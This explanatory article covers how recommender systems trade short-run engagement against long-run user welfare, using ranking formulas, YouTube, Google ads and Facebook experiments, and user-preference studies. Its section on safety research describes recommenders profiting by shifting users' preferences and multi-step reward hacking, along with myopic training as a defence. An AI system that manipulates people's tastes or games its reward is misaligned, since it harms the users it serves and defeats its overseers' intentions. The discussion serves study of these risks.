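# Short-horizon engagement optimization and long-run user welfare in recommender systems

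## How recommenders learn, and what a training horizon is

A recommender system is software that selects a few items to show a particular person from a stock too large to look through, such as posts in a social feed, the next video, or songs in a playlist. Modern systems mostly do this with a model trained on records of what people did with earlier items. The model predicts what this person will do with each new item, and the service shows the items with the best predictions. Clicks and minutes of viewing are recorded immediately and in enormous numbers, but the service learns only later, if at all, whether the person comes back next month or is glad to have spent the evening that way. Training on later signals takes into account effects that the immediate ones miss, but it also rewards the system for changing people into users who are easier to engage.

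### From catalogue to feed

Industrial recommenders usually work in three stages, which *E2E-GRec* (2025) outlines. Candidate generation cuts billions of items to a small subset. A ranking model scores that subset for clicks or dwell time, which is how long a person stays on an item. A re-ranking step adjusts the order for variety, fairness or revenue.

X (2026), the former Twitter, has published enough of the code behind its "For You" feed to let an outsider follow one request through. When someone opens the app, the system loads that person's recent activity and the list of accounts they follow. It collects recent posts from those accounts. To find posts by strangers, it represents the user and every post as lists of numbers and takes the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts by accounts the user has blocked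 or muted. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, then estimates the probability of fifteen actions for each remaining post, among them a like, a reply, a click, a follow, a block and a report. (Predicting several responses at once is common practice, as *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) notes.) The score of a post is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

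X added its working weights in August 2026. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply or quote 5 and a share by copied link 20, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*. On the Russian site SecurityLab, Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, gives the negative weights, which are −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts, so some readers were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note to correct them. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. If it were exactly a thousand times less likely, the report term would be a little under half the size of the like term.

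Antipov reports that after the system computes the sum, it scales down the scores of repeated posts by one author and multiplies the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75. Kumari explains in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X kept some parts private, including the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

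The ranking model supplies the probabilities, and the platform's weights set how much each response counts. Platforms often revise these weights, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted about Twitter's earlier formula. Platforms also make such judgments before ranking. Many systems run separate candidate routes for watch time, explicit interactions and new items, and give each route a share of a fixed budget, as *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes.

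Some newer designs merge the stages. *LazUnirec* (2026) does this to avoid encoding the same user history twice and to keep the stages from optimizing for different things. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) replaces the whole cascade with one model but still combines its separate scores with fixed weights. Merging the stages does not by itself lengthen the training horizon. *UNIQUE* (2026) lists relevance, click-through, watch duration and completion as the targets for its unified feed model, and all of them concern the item currently on the screen.

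### The feedback loop

The person taps, watches, scrolls past or leaves. The service logs the response, and engineers train the next version of the model on the logs. A recommender therefore learns from data that its own earlier choices helped to produce, which creates a feedback loop. The logs hold no response to items that nobody saw, so a wrong prediction that people dislike some kind of item can go uncorrected. The loop also operates between training runs. X's model bases its predictions on the last 128 posts a user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, so an evening spent watching football clips can change the next day's feed without any change to the model.

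A recommender can also change its audience. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a system scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Its score will rise if its predictions improve or if its set of users becomes more predictable. An outlet that publishes inflammatory material may attract people with extreme views and drive moderate readers away, which may raise the recommender's measured performance. Individual users' interests can also change. Auto-induced distributional shift is any change in a learning system's input data caused by the system's own outputs.

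### Engagement, welfare and preference shift

Engagement here means behavior a platform can log, such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Retention, meaning whether and how soon users come back to the service, is the part of engagement that takes longest to observe. User welfare means how well the service serves the user's life over time, whether or not the logs show it. Psychology helps make this idea more specific. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) summarizes established theories that connect well-being with functioning well and with a favorable view of one's own life and relationships.

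Retention is an imperfect link between engagement and welfare. It gives some evidence of welfare because people tend to abandon services that waste their time. But someone who opens an app every night may value it or may have tried for months to stop, and the log entries are identical in both cases.

A policy is the rule by which a recommender turns what it knows of a user into the items it shows. A preference shift is a change in what a user wants or responds to, and an induced shift is one that the recommender caused. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, represent the user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers u_t and the item the user chose as another list x_t. The value the user gets from engaging with the item is the product of the two lists (multiply entry by entry, then add). This product can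 rise because x_t has moved towards u_t, which is what people ordinarily mean by a good recommendation, or because u_t itself has moved. Standard engagement measures assign no value, positive or negative, to movement in u_t, so a recommender could completely change a person's tastes and still count as successful if the person stayed engaged.

### Discounting the future

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, has a standard way to say how far ahead training looks. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems*, describe how it carries over. The state is the user's history so far, the action is the item shown, and the reward comes from the user's feedback. Write r_t for the reward t steps from now. The learner then tries to maximize the discounted return:

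G = r_0 + γr_1 + γ²r_2 + … = Σ γ^t r_t

The discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of a reward for each step further into the future. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value at γ = 0.9 and less than 0.1% at γ = 0.5. The training horizon is roughly 1/(1−γ) steps, and its length in time depends on what counts as a step. With γ = 0.99 the horizon is about a hundred steps, which might be one long evening if each short video is a step and more than three months if each day is.

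Setting γ = 0 removes every term except r_0. Training then credits each recommendation only with the user's immediate response, which is called short-horizon, or myopic, training. A click that leads the user to make three fewer visits later gets the same reward as one that doesn't, so these later effects on the user don't influence what the system learns to do.

Many recommenders are myopic even though their code contains no γ. If a service shows the items with the highest predicted immediate response, it is in effect maximizing r_0. Carroll and colleagues describe recommender policies as traditionally myopic, and training for long-term engagement as a growing trend. Hand-set weights make the distinction somewhat less clear. If somebody at X chose a weight of 20 for a copied link because such links bring people back next week, the score takes next week into account through that person's judgment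 rather than through training on what happened that week.

### A worked example

Suppose a service can show a user one of two items on each visit. The clickbait item gets a click with probability 0.5, and the user returns with probability 0.8. The solid item gets a click with probability 0.4, and the user returns with probability 0.95. Each click gives a reward of 1, and there are no other rewards. For simplicity, we assume the chance of return depends only on the item shown.

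Let p be the click probability and let r, without a subscript, be the return probability. Always showing the same item yields p now and, with probability r, a repeat of the same situation one step later. Its value V therefore satisfies V = p + γrV, which gives

V = p / (1 − γr)

At γ = 0 the values are just the click probabilities, so clickbait has the higher value, 0.5 to 0.4. As γ grows, the solid item's better return rate counts for more. The two values are equal where 0.5(1 − 0.95γ) = 0.4(1 − 0.8γ), at γ of about 0.65, and above that point the solid item has the higher value. This is a good argument for a long horizon, because the myopic learner loses users faster in exchange for one extra click per ten recommendations.

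Now suppose a user is certain to return. The best item for the user's present taste earns 0.5 a round, so showing it forever is worth 0.5/(1−γ). A provocative item earns only 0.3 the first time, but it changes what the user responds to, so the service can earn 0.8 in every later round. Showing the provocative item first is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.8γ/(1−γ). The service loses 0.2 in the first round and gains 0.3 in each later one, so it does better with the provocative item whenever γ exceeds 0.2/(0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4.

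| γ | Clickbait | Solid item | Leave the taste alone | Change the taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.67 | 2.17 |
| 0.9 | 1.79 | 2.76 | 5.00 | 7.50 |

With these numbers, a platform that applies a single γ to both situations cannot avoid both problems. Any γ high enough to make the learner drop the clickbait also leads it to change the user's tastes, and at γ = 0.5 the learner both shows clickbait and changes tastes. If the changed user were worth 0.55 a round instead of 0.8, the learner would change tastes only above γ = 0.8, and a γ between 0.65 and 0.8 would avoid both problems. But the platform would have to know these quantities to find that range, and they presumably differ from user to user.

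Neither sum includes the user's welfare. The solid item wins at high γ because its return probability is 0.95, and an item with the same figures would win even if people came back to it out of compulsion. The label "provocative" doesn't affect the calculation either. If the first item had introduced the user to chamber music, slightly reducing clicks but leading to years of pleasure, every figure in the last two columns would be the same.

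### Why some safety researchers favor short horizons

At γ = 0 a learner gains nothing from the change in taste, because all the resulting reward comes in later rounds. Krueger and colleagues argue more generally that a shift in the users can improve only future performance, so a learner that optimizes present reward alone has no incentive to cause one.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have applied the same reasoning to reward hacking, in which an AI agent scores well by means its designers would reject. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes hacks that consist of a single bad action from hacks that need several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward. Training at γ = 0 gives an action no credit for later rewards, which removes the incentive for multi-step hacks, even those no human could have detected. This is attractive for recommenders because nobody has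 to specify in advance which changes to a user would be manipulative.

Training on a short horizon sacrifices foresight. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on building safe myopic agents, describes a button that pays +1 now and −10 in the next episode. A learner that counts only the present presses it, and clickbait has the same structure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a naive version of myopic training could produce agents incapable of long-term planning. Farquhar and colleagues try to recover some foresight by adding to the immediate reward an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing its outcome. They concede that the method cannot fix single-step faults, which include clickbait because it earns a high immediate reward. Denton and colleagues, writing about chatbots trained on users' momentary ratings, use "myopia"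 to name the problem itself.

Setting γ = 0 removes the learner's incentive to change people but doesn't prevent it from changing them. In the example, the myopic learner passes over the provocative item only because its immediate reward of 0.3 is less than the alternative's 0.5. If that item had earned 0.6 on its first showing, the same learner would have chosen it for the immediate reward, and the user's taste would still have changed.

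## Training on clicks and watch time, and the later costs it misses

People decide whether to click on a video from its title and thumbnail, before they have seen any of it, so a recommender trained on clicks alone learns to favor videos with attractive titles and thumbnails. YouTube had this problem until 2012. In a post from that year, *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, YouTube explained that it had designed its search results and suggested videos to drive views, which rewarded videos that attracted clicks over videos that kept people watching. The post gives thumbnails showing cleavage as an example of what attracted clicks.

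### YouTube's switch to watch time

In March 2012 YouTube began to favor suggested videos that increased the time people spent watching. It later extended the change to search and summed up the experimental results as "less clicking, more watching." Views fell sharply. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* describes how Cristos Goodrow, an engineer behind the change, alternated between pride and panic until the data showed that as many people were visiting as before and watch time was rising.

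Published reports agree that people watched each YouTube video for longer, but differ on how much longer. Business Insider, citing AdWeek, reported that the average rose from one minute to four within a year. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported a 17% rise, from 3.39 minutes in January 2012 to 3.95 some months later. Softpedia also reported that total viewing time fell along with views, whereas YouTube reported that total viewing time rose immediately after the switch to watch time. Softpedia dates the fall in views from January, two months before the switch, so its figures may reflect other changes too.

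The switch to watch time dealt with videos that people click on and then abandon, but it didn't settle how much a minute of watching is worth to the viewer. In its post, YouTube treated more watching as a sign that viewers were happier, which is often true. But watch time also rises when someone needs forty minutes of videos to learn how to fix a tap, when a single five-minute video would have been enough. Some video makers responded to the new measure by shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, and others padded theirs to collect more minutes. YouTube told both groups that this could backfire, because it was looking at how much a video added to the whole viewing session. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube had new metrics by 2019, including one for "quality watch time", but the company would not tell Fortune whether it had abandoned the older measure.

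### How the 2016 model predicted watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the system YouTube ran four years after the switch. The system is now historical, but its ranking model is a concrete example of how training on watch time can work.

YouTube used one neural network to narrow millions of videos to a few hundred candidates for each user, and a second to score those candidates. The second network's inputs included the IDs of the candidate and of the last video the user had watched, each converted into a learned list of numbers. Other inputs were quantities, such as the time since the user last watched something on the same topic. YouTube rescaled each quantity to between 0 and 1 and also supplied its square and square root, which made curved relationships easier to learn. The network combined all these inputs into a single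 number, x.

The training examples were impressions, meaning occasions when the service showed a video to a user as a suggestion. An ordinary logistic regression would treat x as the logarithm of the odds of a click. If p is the probability of a click, the odds are p/(1−p), and

p/(1−p) = e^x

YouTube changed how much each training example counted. An impression without a click had a weight of 1, and an impression with a click had a weight equal to the time the user then spent watching the video. *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*, a blog post on the method, sets out these weights and derives their effect.

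Take N impressions with identical inputs, k of which led to clicks, and let S be the total time watched after those clicks. Training looks for the p that maximizes

S · log p + (N − k) · log(1 − p)

At the maximum the derivative is zero, so S/p = (N − k)/(1 − p), which rearranges to

p/(1−p) = S/(N − k)

YouTube wanted to estimate the average watch time per impression, S/N. The odds differ only because they divide total watch time by the impressions without clicks instead of by all impressions. If P = k/N is the true click rate, the odds equal the average watch time multiplied by 1/(1−P). They are about 5% too high for a video that 5% of people click on, and would be double the right value at a click rate of 50%. The approximation works because people ignore most of the suggestions they see. When a user opened the site, the system could estimate the expected watch time for each candidate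 just by computing e^x.

The following invented figures compare a misleading thumbnail with a plain one. Watch time is in minutes.

| Thumbnail | Impressions | Clicks | Average time per click | Odds after training | True time per impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading | 1,000 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| Plain | 1,000 | 40 | 6 | 0.250 | 0.240 |

A model trained on clicks would rank the misleading thumbnail first by a factor of 2.5. The weighted model would rank the plain one first by a factor of 4.5, close to the true factor of 4.8. Covington and colleagues chose weighting for the same reason, noting that ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that users do not finish.

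This model is still myopic. The weight on a click is the time spent on that one video, so what the user watched next, and whether they came back the following day, had no effect on it. In the terms of the discounted return, YouTube had changed the unit of r_0 from clicks to minutes and left γ at 0. That is a shorter horizon than the one in its 2012 post, which promised to count the views that followed as well. (Google later tried reinforcement learning on YouTube to take more of the future into account.)

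### What rankers predict now

Watch time is now one prediction among many. Meta describes its ranking systems in short public documents called system cards. In July 2026, *Facebook Reels AI system* listed how long a person is likely to watch a reel (a short video) among its significant predictions. *Instagram Reels Chaining AI system* listed the chance that a person will watch for less than three seconds and the chance that they will reuse the reel's audio in their own video. The three-second prediction addresses the same problem as YouTube's switch, since it identifies videos that people are likely to abandon almost at once. According to *Facebook Video AI system*, a lightweight model first selects about 1,000 videos, and the system then orders them by how likely the person is to engage with them.

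X's ranker predicts viewing time as well as the probabilities of likes, replies and other actions. *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a walk-through of the published code, lists viewing time as a continuous output, alongside the probability that someone watches a video to completion. PPC Land, a trade publication, explains that X blocks the model from comparing candidate posts with one another, so a post's score does not depend on which others are in the batch. This lets X store and reuse scores, but it also means that the model cannot lower an angry post's score to account for four other angry posts that will appear above it. X has to handle this kind of build-up with separate rules, including its penalty for repeated posts by one author.

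All of these predictions are about what a person will do with the item in front of them. PPC Land reported that Meta has also added a model based on user surveys to Facebook Reels, but a survey answer about a video is still an early response to it. If a recommendation makes people less willing to click or visit a month later, none of these predictions will reflect that.

### How Google measured ad blindness

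Such harms can later reduce a company's own clicks, visits or revenue. Google measured one of these effects in search advertising. The auction that selects search ads is a kind of ranker because it chooses ads partly by how likely the user is to click on them. Its immediate reward is the advertiser's payment. In *Focusing on the Long-term*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether the ads people see today change how readily they click on ads later. The researchers call a learned decline in clicking "ads blindness" and a learned rise "ads sightedness."

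Companies usually judge a change with an A/B test. They randomly assign users to the current version, A, or the changed version, B, and compare what the two groups do. Suppose B shows more ads. After three months, users in the B group may behave differently both because they are seeing more ads now and because they have three months' experience of seeing more ads. The term "learning" refers only to the effect of that experience.

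The learning is usually much smaller than the immediate effect, although at Google's scale even a change of 0.1% matters. A companion article by the same researchers, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), explains why the learning is hard to measure. The immediate effect drifts with the seasons and with other changes to the search system, and even a small drift can hide the learning. The researchers found it practically impossible to correct for the drift statistically, so they changed the experiment.

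Let m(served, history) be the number of ad clicks per thousand searches, where the first letter is the version people see today and the second is the version they are used to. The difference between the two groups then has two parts:

m(B, B) − m(A, A) = [m(B, A) − m(A, A)] + [m(B, B) − m(B, A)]

The first bracket is the immediate effect of B, and the second is the effect of learning. An ordinary A/B test measures m(A, A) and m(B, B). To separate the two effects, the researchers also needed m(B, A), the behavior of people who are used to A but see B today.

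Google researchers ran a second experiment to measure how long-term exposure to B changed users' habits. They tracked browsers by their cookies, which are small identifying files. Each day they drew a new random set of cookies from a large pool that otherwise received A, and showed B to that set for the day. They compared these users, whose habits had formed under A, with the long-term B group. Both groups saw B that day, so any difference between them had to come from their histories. By repeating the comparison daily, the researchers could follow the change in habits as it happened.

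A simpler method is to end the test by switching both groups to A. Any difference that remains, m(A, B) − m(A, A), again comes from history. But the researchers learn nothing until the test is over, which can take months.

In a hypothetical example, people used to A make 100 ad clicks per thousand searches under A and 106 on their first day with B, which shows more ads. After three months of B, people make 98. The immediate effect is +6 and the learning effect is −8, so the extra ads produce a net loss of two clicks per thousand searches.

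Google observed this kind of learning when it tracked ten changes to the number of ads and how it ranked them. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along an exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten. People became more willing to click after seeing good ads and less willing after seeing poor ones, with quality measured by how relevant the ads were and how good the pages behind them were.

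One objection is that people delete cookies, so the cookies that last three months may belong to unusual users, which might explain the apparent learning. Hohnhold and colleagues reply that there is no obvious reason why ad quality should predict such a bias, and they also ran control tests in which no learning should appear. Their answer is reasonable, but their method measures whole groups, so it cannot distinguish many people each clicking slightly less from a few people who have stopped clicking.

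The method would need more care in a personalized feed, because the daily comparison is valid only if the two groups given version B see equivalent things. A recommender chooses items based on each person's history, so people with three months of B would receive different items from people new to it. The measured difference would then mix changes in the users with changes in what the system shows them.

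### What Google changed

In 2011 Google altered its auction to account for the long-term effect of showing each ad. Internal slides that the US Department of Justice (2023) used as an exhibit in its antitrust case against Google give the form of the calculation:

long-term value = bid × predicted click rate − β

Here β is the cost of the blindness the ad causes. Suppose one advertiser bids $2 for an ad with a 3% click rate and another bids $1 for an ad with a 5% click rate. The first ad is worth 6 cents per showing and the second 5 cents. If the first also causes 2 cents' worth of blindness and the second half a cent's worth, their values fall to 4 cents and 4.5 cents, and the second ad wins. The auction still runs in an instant and scores each ad separately, but it now subtracts a later cost that Google has estimated from long experiments.

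Google also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues estimated that users would respond well enough to raise long-term revenue on balance, and their companion article reports that the change was good for both users and the business. In a short test, keeping the ads would have looked better. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the study, explains that extra ads raise revenue at first, but the company has to fill the added places with weaker ads. Over time, people look at and click on ads less and are less likely to come back.

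The slides describe a similar case, called Melting Pot. Google made it harder for weak ads to qualify for the page, which dramatically cut the number of ads. Revenue per thousand searches fell steeply at first but recovered after several weeks, and total revenue recovered after several months. People also began to search more, by about 0.4% in the slides' latest results. Google prepared the slides for its own staff, so they are useful support for the published account.

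### Facebook's year of fewer notifications

Facebook found that sending more notifications could reduce use of the app in the long run. Five Meta data scientists described the experiment in a post quoted in *Analytics at Meta* (2023). They sent one group of users only a few notifications, chosen for relevance. At first, this group visited Facebook less. The team suspected that satisfied users would eventually use the app more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. Visits gradually recovered, and by the end of the year the group used Facebook more than people who received the usual number of notifications.

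A notification can produce a visit within minutes, so sending fewer of them loses those visits immediately. The benefit takes longer to appear. The data scientists attribute it to people opening the app more often on their own when they were interrupted less. A few weeks into the experiment, the company could see the lost visits but hardly any of the new ones, and on that evidence it would have gone back to sending more notifications.

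The post is Meta's own account of a result that reflects well on Meta, and it describes one product. Whereas users in the Google study clicked on ads less often, Facebook's users visited the whole service less often when it sent them too many alerts.

Instagram cut its notifications for a different reason. Its earlier model sent them to people who were likely to click, but many of those people would have opened the app anyway, so clicks were a poor measure of a notification's effect even in the short run. Meta (2022) describes a replacement that estimates how much each notification changes a person's activity. Instagram then sent substantially fewer notifications, with no decline in engagement. It avoided a loss without waiting a year because the notifications it stopped sending had achieved nothing.

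Meta's current systems still rely on early responses. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists predictions of whether a person wants a notification and whether they will open the app after receiving it. Instagram has since added penalties for repetitive notifications, and PPC Land reports plans to strengthen these penalties as a person receives more notifications or receives them closer together. Like β in Google's auction, such a penalty adjusts an immediate score for later harm. Google estimated that harm from long experiments, and the accuracy of Instagram's penalty will depend on the evidence its engineers use to set it.

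### Why short tests favor short-run gains

Companies run A/B tests on changes to ranking models, ranking weights, ads and notifications. Covington and colleagues, for instance, adjusted YouTube's ranking formula based on live tests. The length of a test therefore limits which costs a company can take into account, even if its engineers care about the long run.

The earlier example of extra ads shows how much a short test can miss. The immediate gain was 6 clicks per thousand searches. Suppose the learning follows an exponential curve that would eventually reduce clicks by 10, with 63% of that loss in the first 60 days. This fits the loss of about 8 clicks after three months. A test normally reports the average over its whole length, which hides part of the decline.

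| Length of test | Average effect over the test | Effect on the last day |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +4.9 | +3.9 |
| 3 months | +1.2 | −1.8 |
| 6 months | −0.8 | −3.5 |
| 1 year | −2.4 | −4.0 |

The two-week test shows a clear gain, even though the change eventually causes a loss. The three-month average is still positive, although by then the company is losing clicks every day. A company could catch this sooner by looking at the trend within the test, but it would need a lot of data to distinguish a slow decline from ordinary variation.

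If a change improves the items themselves, its immediate and later effects may both be positive, and a short test will correctly approve it. Sometimes people need time to get used to a new design, so early results understate its value. But a short test overstates the value of a change that gains clicks or visits now at the expense of later ones, as extra ads and notifications do. If a company tries hundreds of changes and keeps those with the best two-week results, changes of this kind will be overrepresented among the ones it keeps, even if nobody at the company intended to exploit users' patience.

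The losses are also hard to find after a change launches, because everyone then receives it, including both groups in the next test. If version B has made people tired of notifications, a test of version C against version B compares two groups of equally tired people. Ten such launches could each look like a small gain while overall use declined. A company can detect these losses by keeping a holdout group, a small set of users who do not receive the changes, and comparing everyone else with them months later.

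If a team measures minutes per active user, people who quit drop out of the average. A change that drives away occasional visitors can then raise the average, because heavy users make up more of those who remain. The team can remove this error by counting everyone originally assigned to each test group, with zero minutes for those who left. But a two-week test ends before most of the people who will eventually leave because of the change have done so.

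Longer tests would solve much of this, but they are slow and expensive. Each of Google's long-term studies usually took about three months and produced one data point. To consider long-term harm without delaying every decision, the researchers built a model that predicted the long-term effect of a change from early measurements, chiefly of ad quality. The model had few examples to learn from, and the success claimed in the internal slides is limited to small variations in the short-term measurements. Hohnhold and colleagues found changes to the appearance of the page much harder to predict, so a company still has to run a long test for a major redesign.

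## Engagement compared with what users say they want

Google and Facebook discovered the harm from extra ads and notifications because people eventually clicked or visited less. Some harms never reduce clicks or visits, because people keep coming back to a service they wish they used less. To detect these harms, a company or researcher has to compare what people do with other evidence of what they want, such as their survey answers or the limits they set on their own future use.

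### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how people can use a service far more than they would like and still return to it. It compares the user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away.

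Kleinberg and colleagues model the user as two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user automatically goes on to the next one. The reflective self looks ahead and decides whether to open the app, and it can close it whenever an item fails to trigger the impulsive self. The model treats the reflective self's judgment as the user's true welfare. It also assumes that the platform wants its users to be happy but sees only how long they stay, so the harm in the model comes from misreading behavior rather than greed.

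The model needs four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants to watch.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self wants another.
- p is the probability that an item triggers the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness." (It has nothing to do with the click probability called p earlier.)

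The reflective self wants the first item, wants a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of wanted items is therefore 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1−q), and each gives a net benefit of v − W. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user still can't leave until an item fails to trigger the impulsive self. That adds p + p² + … = p/(1−p) unwanted items on average. Each of them costs W, because it takes up time and gives nothing back. Session length T and welfare per session S are then

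T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self never opens the app, and both T and S are zero.

The platform observes T but not S. If A is the number of wanted items and B is the number of unwanted ones, then T = A + B and S = (v − W)A − WB. With v and W fixed, a change that lengthens sessions reduces welfare if it adds more than (v − W)/W unwanted items for each extra wanted one. For v = 3 and W = 1, that limit is two unwanted items per extra wanted one. If the change adds no wanted items, any increase in session length reduces welfare.

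The following figures use v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and change only the moreishness of the feed.

| p | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, a session would contain 11.5 unwanted items and leave the user worse off by 1.5, so the user stays away. If a platform raised p in small steps, sessions would almost triple in length and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can change only moreishness, the setting with the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare. They connect the sudden drop to people who quit "cold turkey," who are often among the heaviest users. Retention does not fall before the drop, since the user still opens the app every time at p = 0.9,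 despite having lost nine-tenths of the benefit.

Session length also can't distinguish this decline from a real improvement. If the service found material that held the reflective self's interest for six items instead of five, sessions would average six items, the same as at p = 0.5, but welfare would be 12 instead of 9.

Engagement can rise while welfare falls, even when users have no impulsive self. If p is 0 and the service replaces short videos with padded ones, so that q rises to 0.9 and v falls to 1.8, sessions double to ten items but welfare falls from 10 to 8. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging feed is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or keep people longer with lower-value items.

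Moreish items can also be good ones. If value rises with moreishness, so that v = 3 + p, welfare in the example climbs from 10 to about 11.5 at p = 0.55 and then starts to fall. Session length keeps rising until p reaches about 0.94, where sessions average almost 20 items and welfare is zero. If no item is very moreish and all items have about the same value, maximizing engagement is nearly ideal. For instance, if every p is at most 0.05, every v is within 0.1 of 3 and the best feed holds people for five items, maximizing engagement lowers welfare by at most about 1.2 out of roughly 10. A platform therefore needs to know how moreish its items are and how their value varies before it can judge whether a rise in engagement is good for users.

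### What a break can show

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could learn this from how people react to design changes. Autoplay raises p because it removes a moment when the reflective self could step in, and a reminder to take a break lowers it. They show that mixing different kinds of items averages their values of p, q and v, so one can work out the effect of a break.

In the model, a break is an item that has no value, never triggers the impulsive self and leaves the user's interest unchanged. If every tenth item is a break, session length in the feed with p = 0.9 falls from 14 to about 10, and welfare rises from 1 to about 5. In the feed with p = 0, welfare falls slightly, from 10 to 9.4, because the breaks are a nuisance. If many people leave as soon as they see a break, that is evidence that impulse was keeping them there. But a company that judged breaks by engagement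 would remove them from the feeds where they helped most.

Similarly, a company could survey people on how they felt about the session they just finished and compare their answers with its length. In the model, if q is greater than p, very long sessions come mostly from people who wanted more, so satisfaction eventually rises with length. If p is greater than q, it eventually falls. A company can track how many people visit as well as how long they stay, since people with better things to do will be the first to stop using a moreish service.

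The model assumes that users never change, so it leaves out habit. It also assumes that people correctly predict how much a visit will benefit them on average, but evidence from phone users casts doubt on this.

### What Twitter users thought of their timelines

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared what Twitter's algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online platform for paid tasks. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked timeline, covering the page so they couldn't read the tweets yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered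 questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The comparison with recent tweets matters because people choose whom to follow. A timeline may be full of angry posts because the user follows angry people. A difference between the tweets the algorithm selects and the recent tweets shows what the algorithm added to the user's choice of accounts.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance. They measured differences in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 SD is a small effect and 0.5 SD is a medium one.

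| Ranked timeline compared with recent tweets | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 SD each. They made readers feel worse about their opponents (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own side (0.08 SD). The researchers had expected the ranked timeline to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that pleasant feelings bring people back. It made them happier by 0.12 SD, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

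Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the other list, which was just the latest ten tweets, not selected for quality. An algorithm that chose what people wanted should have beaten that list easily. On political tweets, Twitter's algorithm did worse than the unselected list. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranked timeline made people spend more time on the service, so the company's usage figures did not show that users disliked the political tweets the algorithm chose.

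Milli and colleagues then built an alternative timeline from the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated. They scored each tweet 1 for "yes," 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no," and kept the ten with the highest scores, breaking ties at random. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking, and more happiness.

The reduction in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, but hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between the new timeline and Twitter's. Giving people what they asked for in this way might make them calmer, but it might also show them less from people they disagree with. In a further analysis, the researchers broke ties in favor of less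 hostile tweets. This greatly reduced hostility without increasing people's exposure to their own side, which suggests that a small additional rule might avoid the problem.

These re-ranking results are exploratory, and the researchers had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of which Twitter had selected for engagement. A platform could search a much larger pool for civil posts by opponents. The same people also rated each tweet's emotions and said whether they wanted it, so a passing bad mood could have affected both answers. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. The study also captured only a single moment, so it can't show whether a timeline ranked by stated preferences would make users happier after six months.

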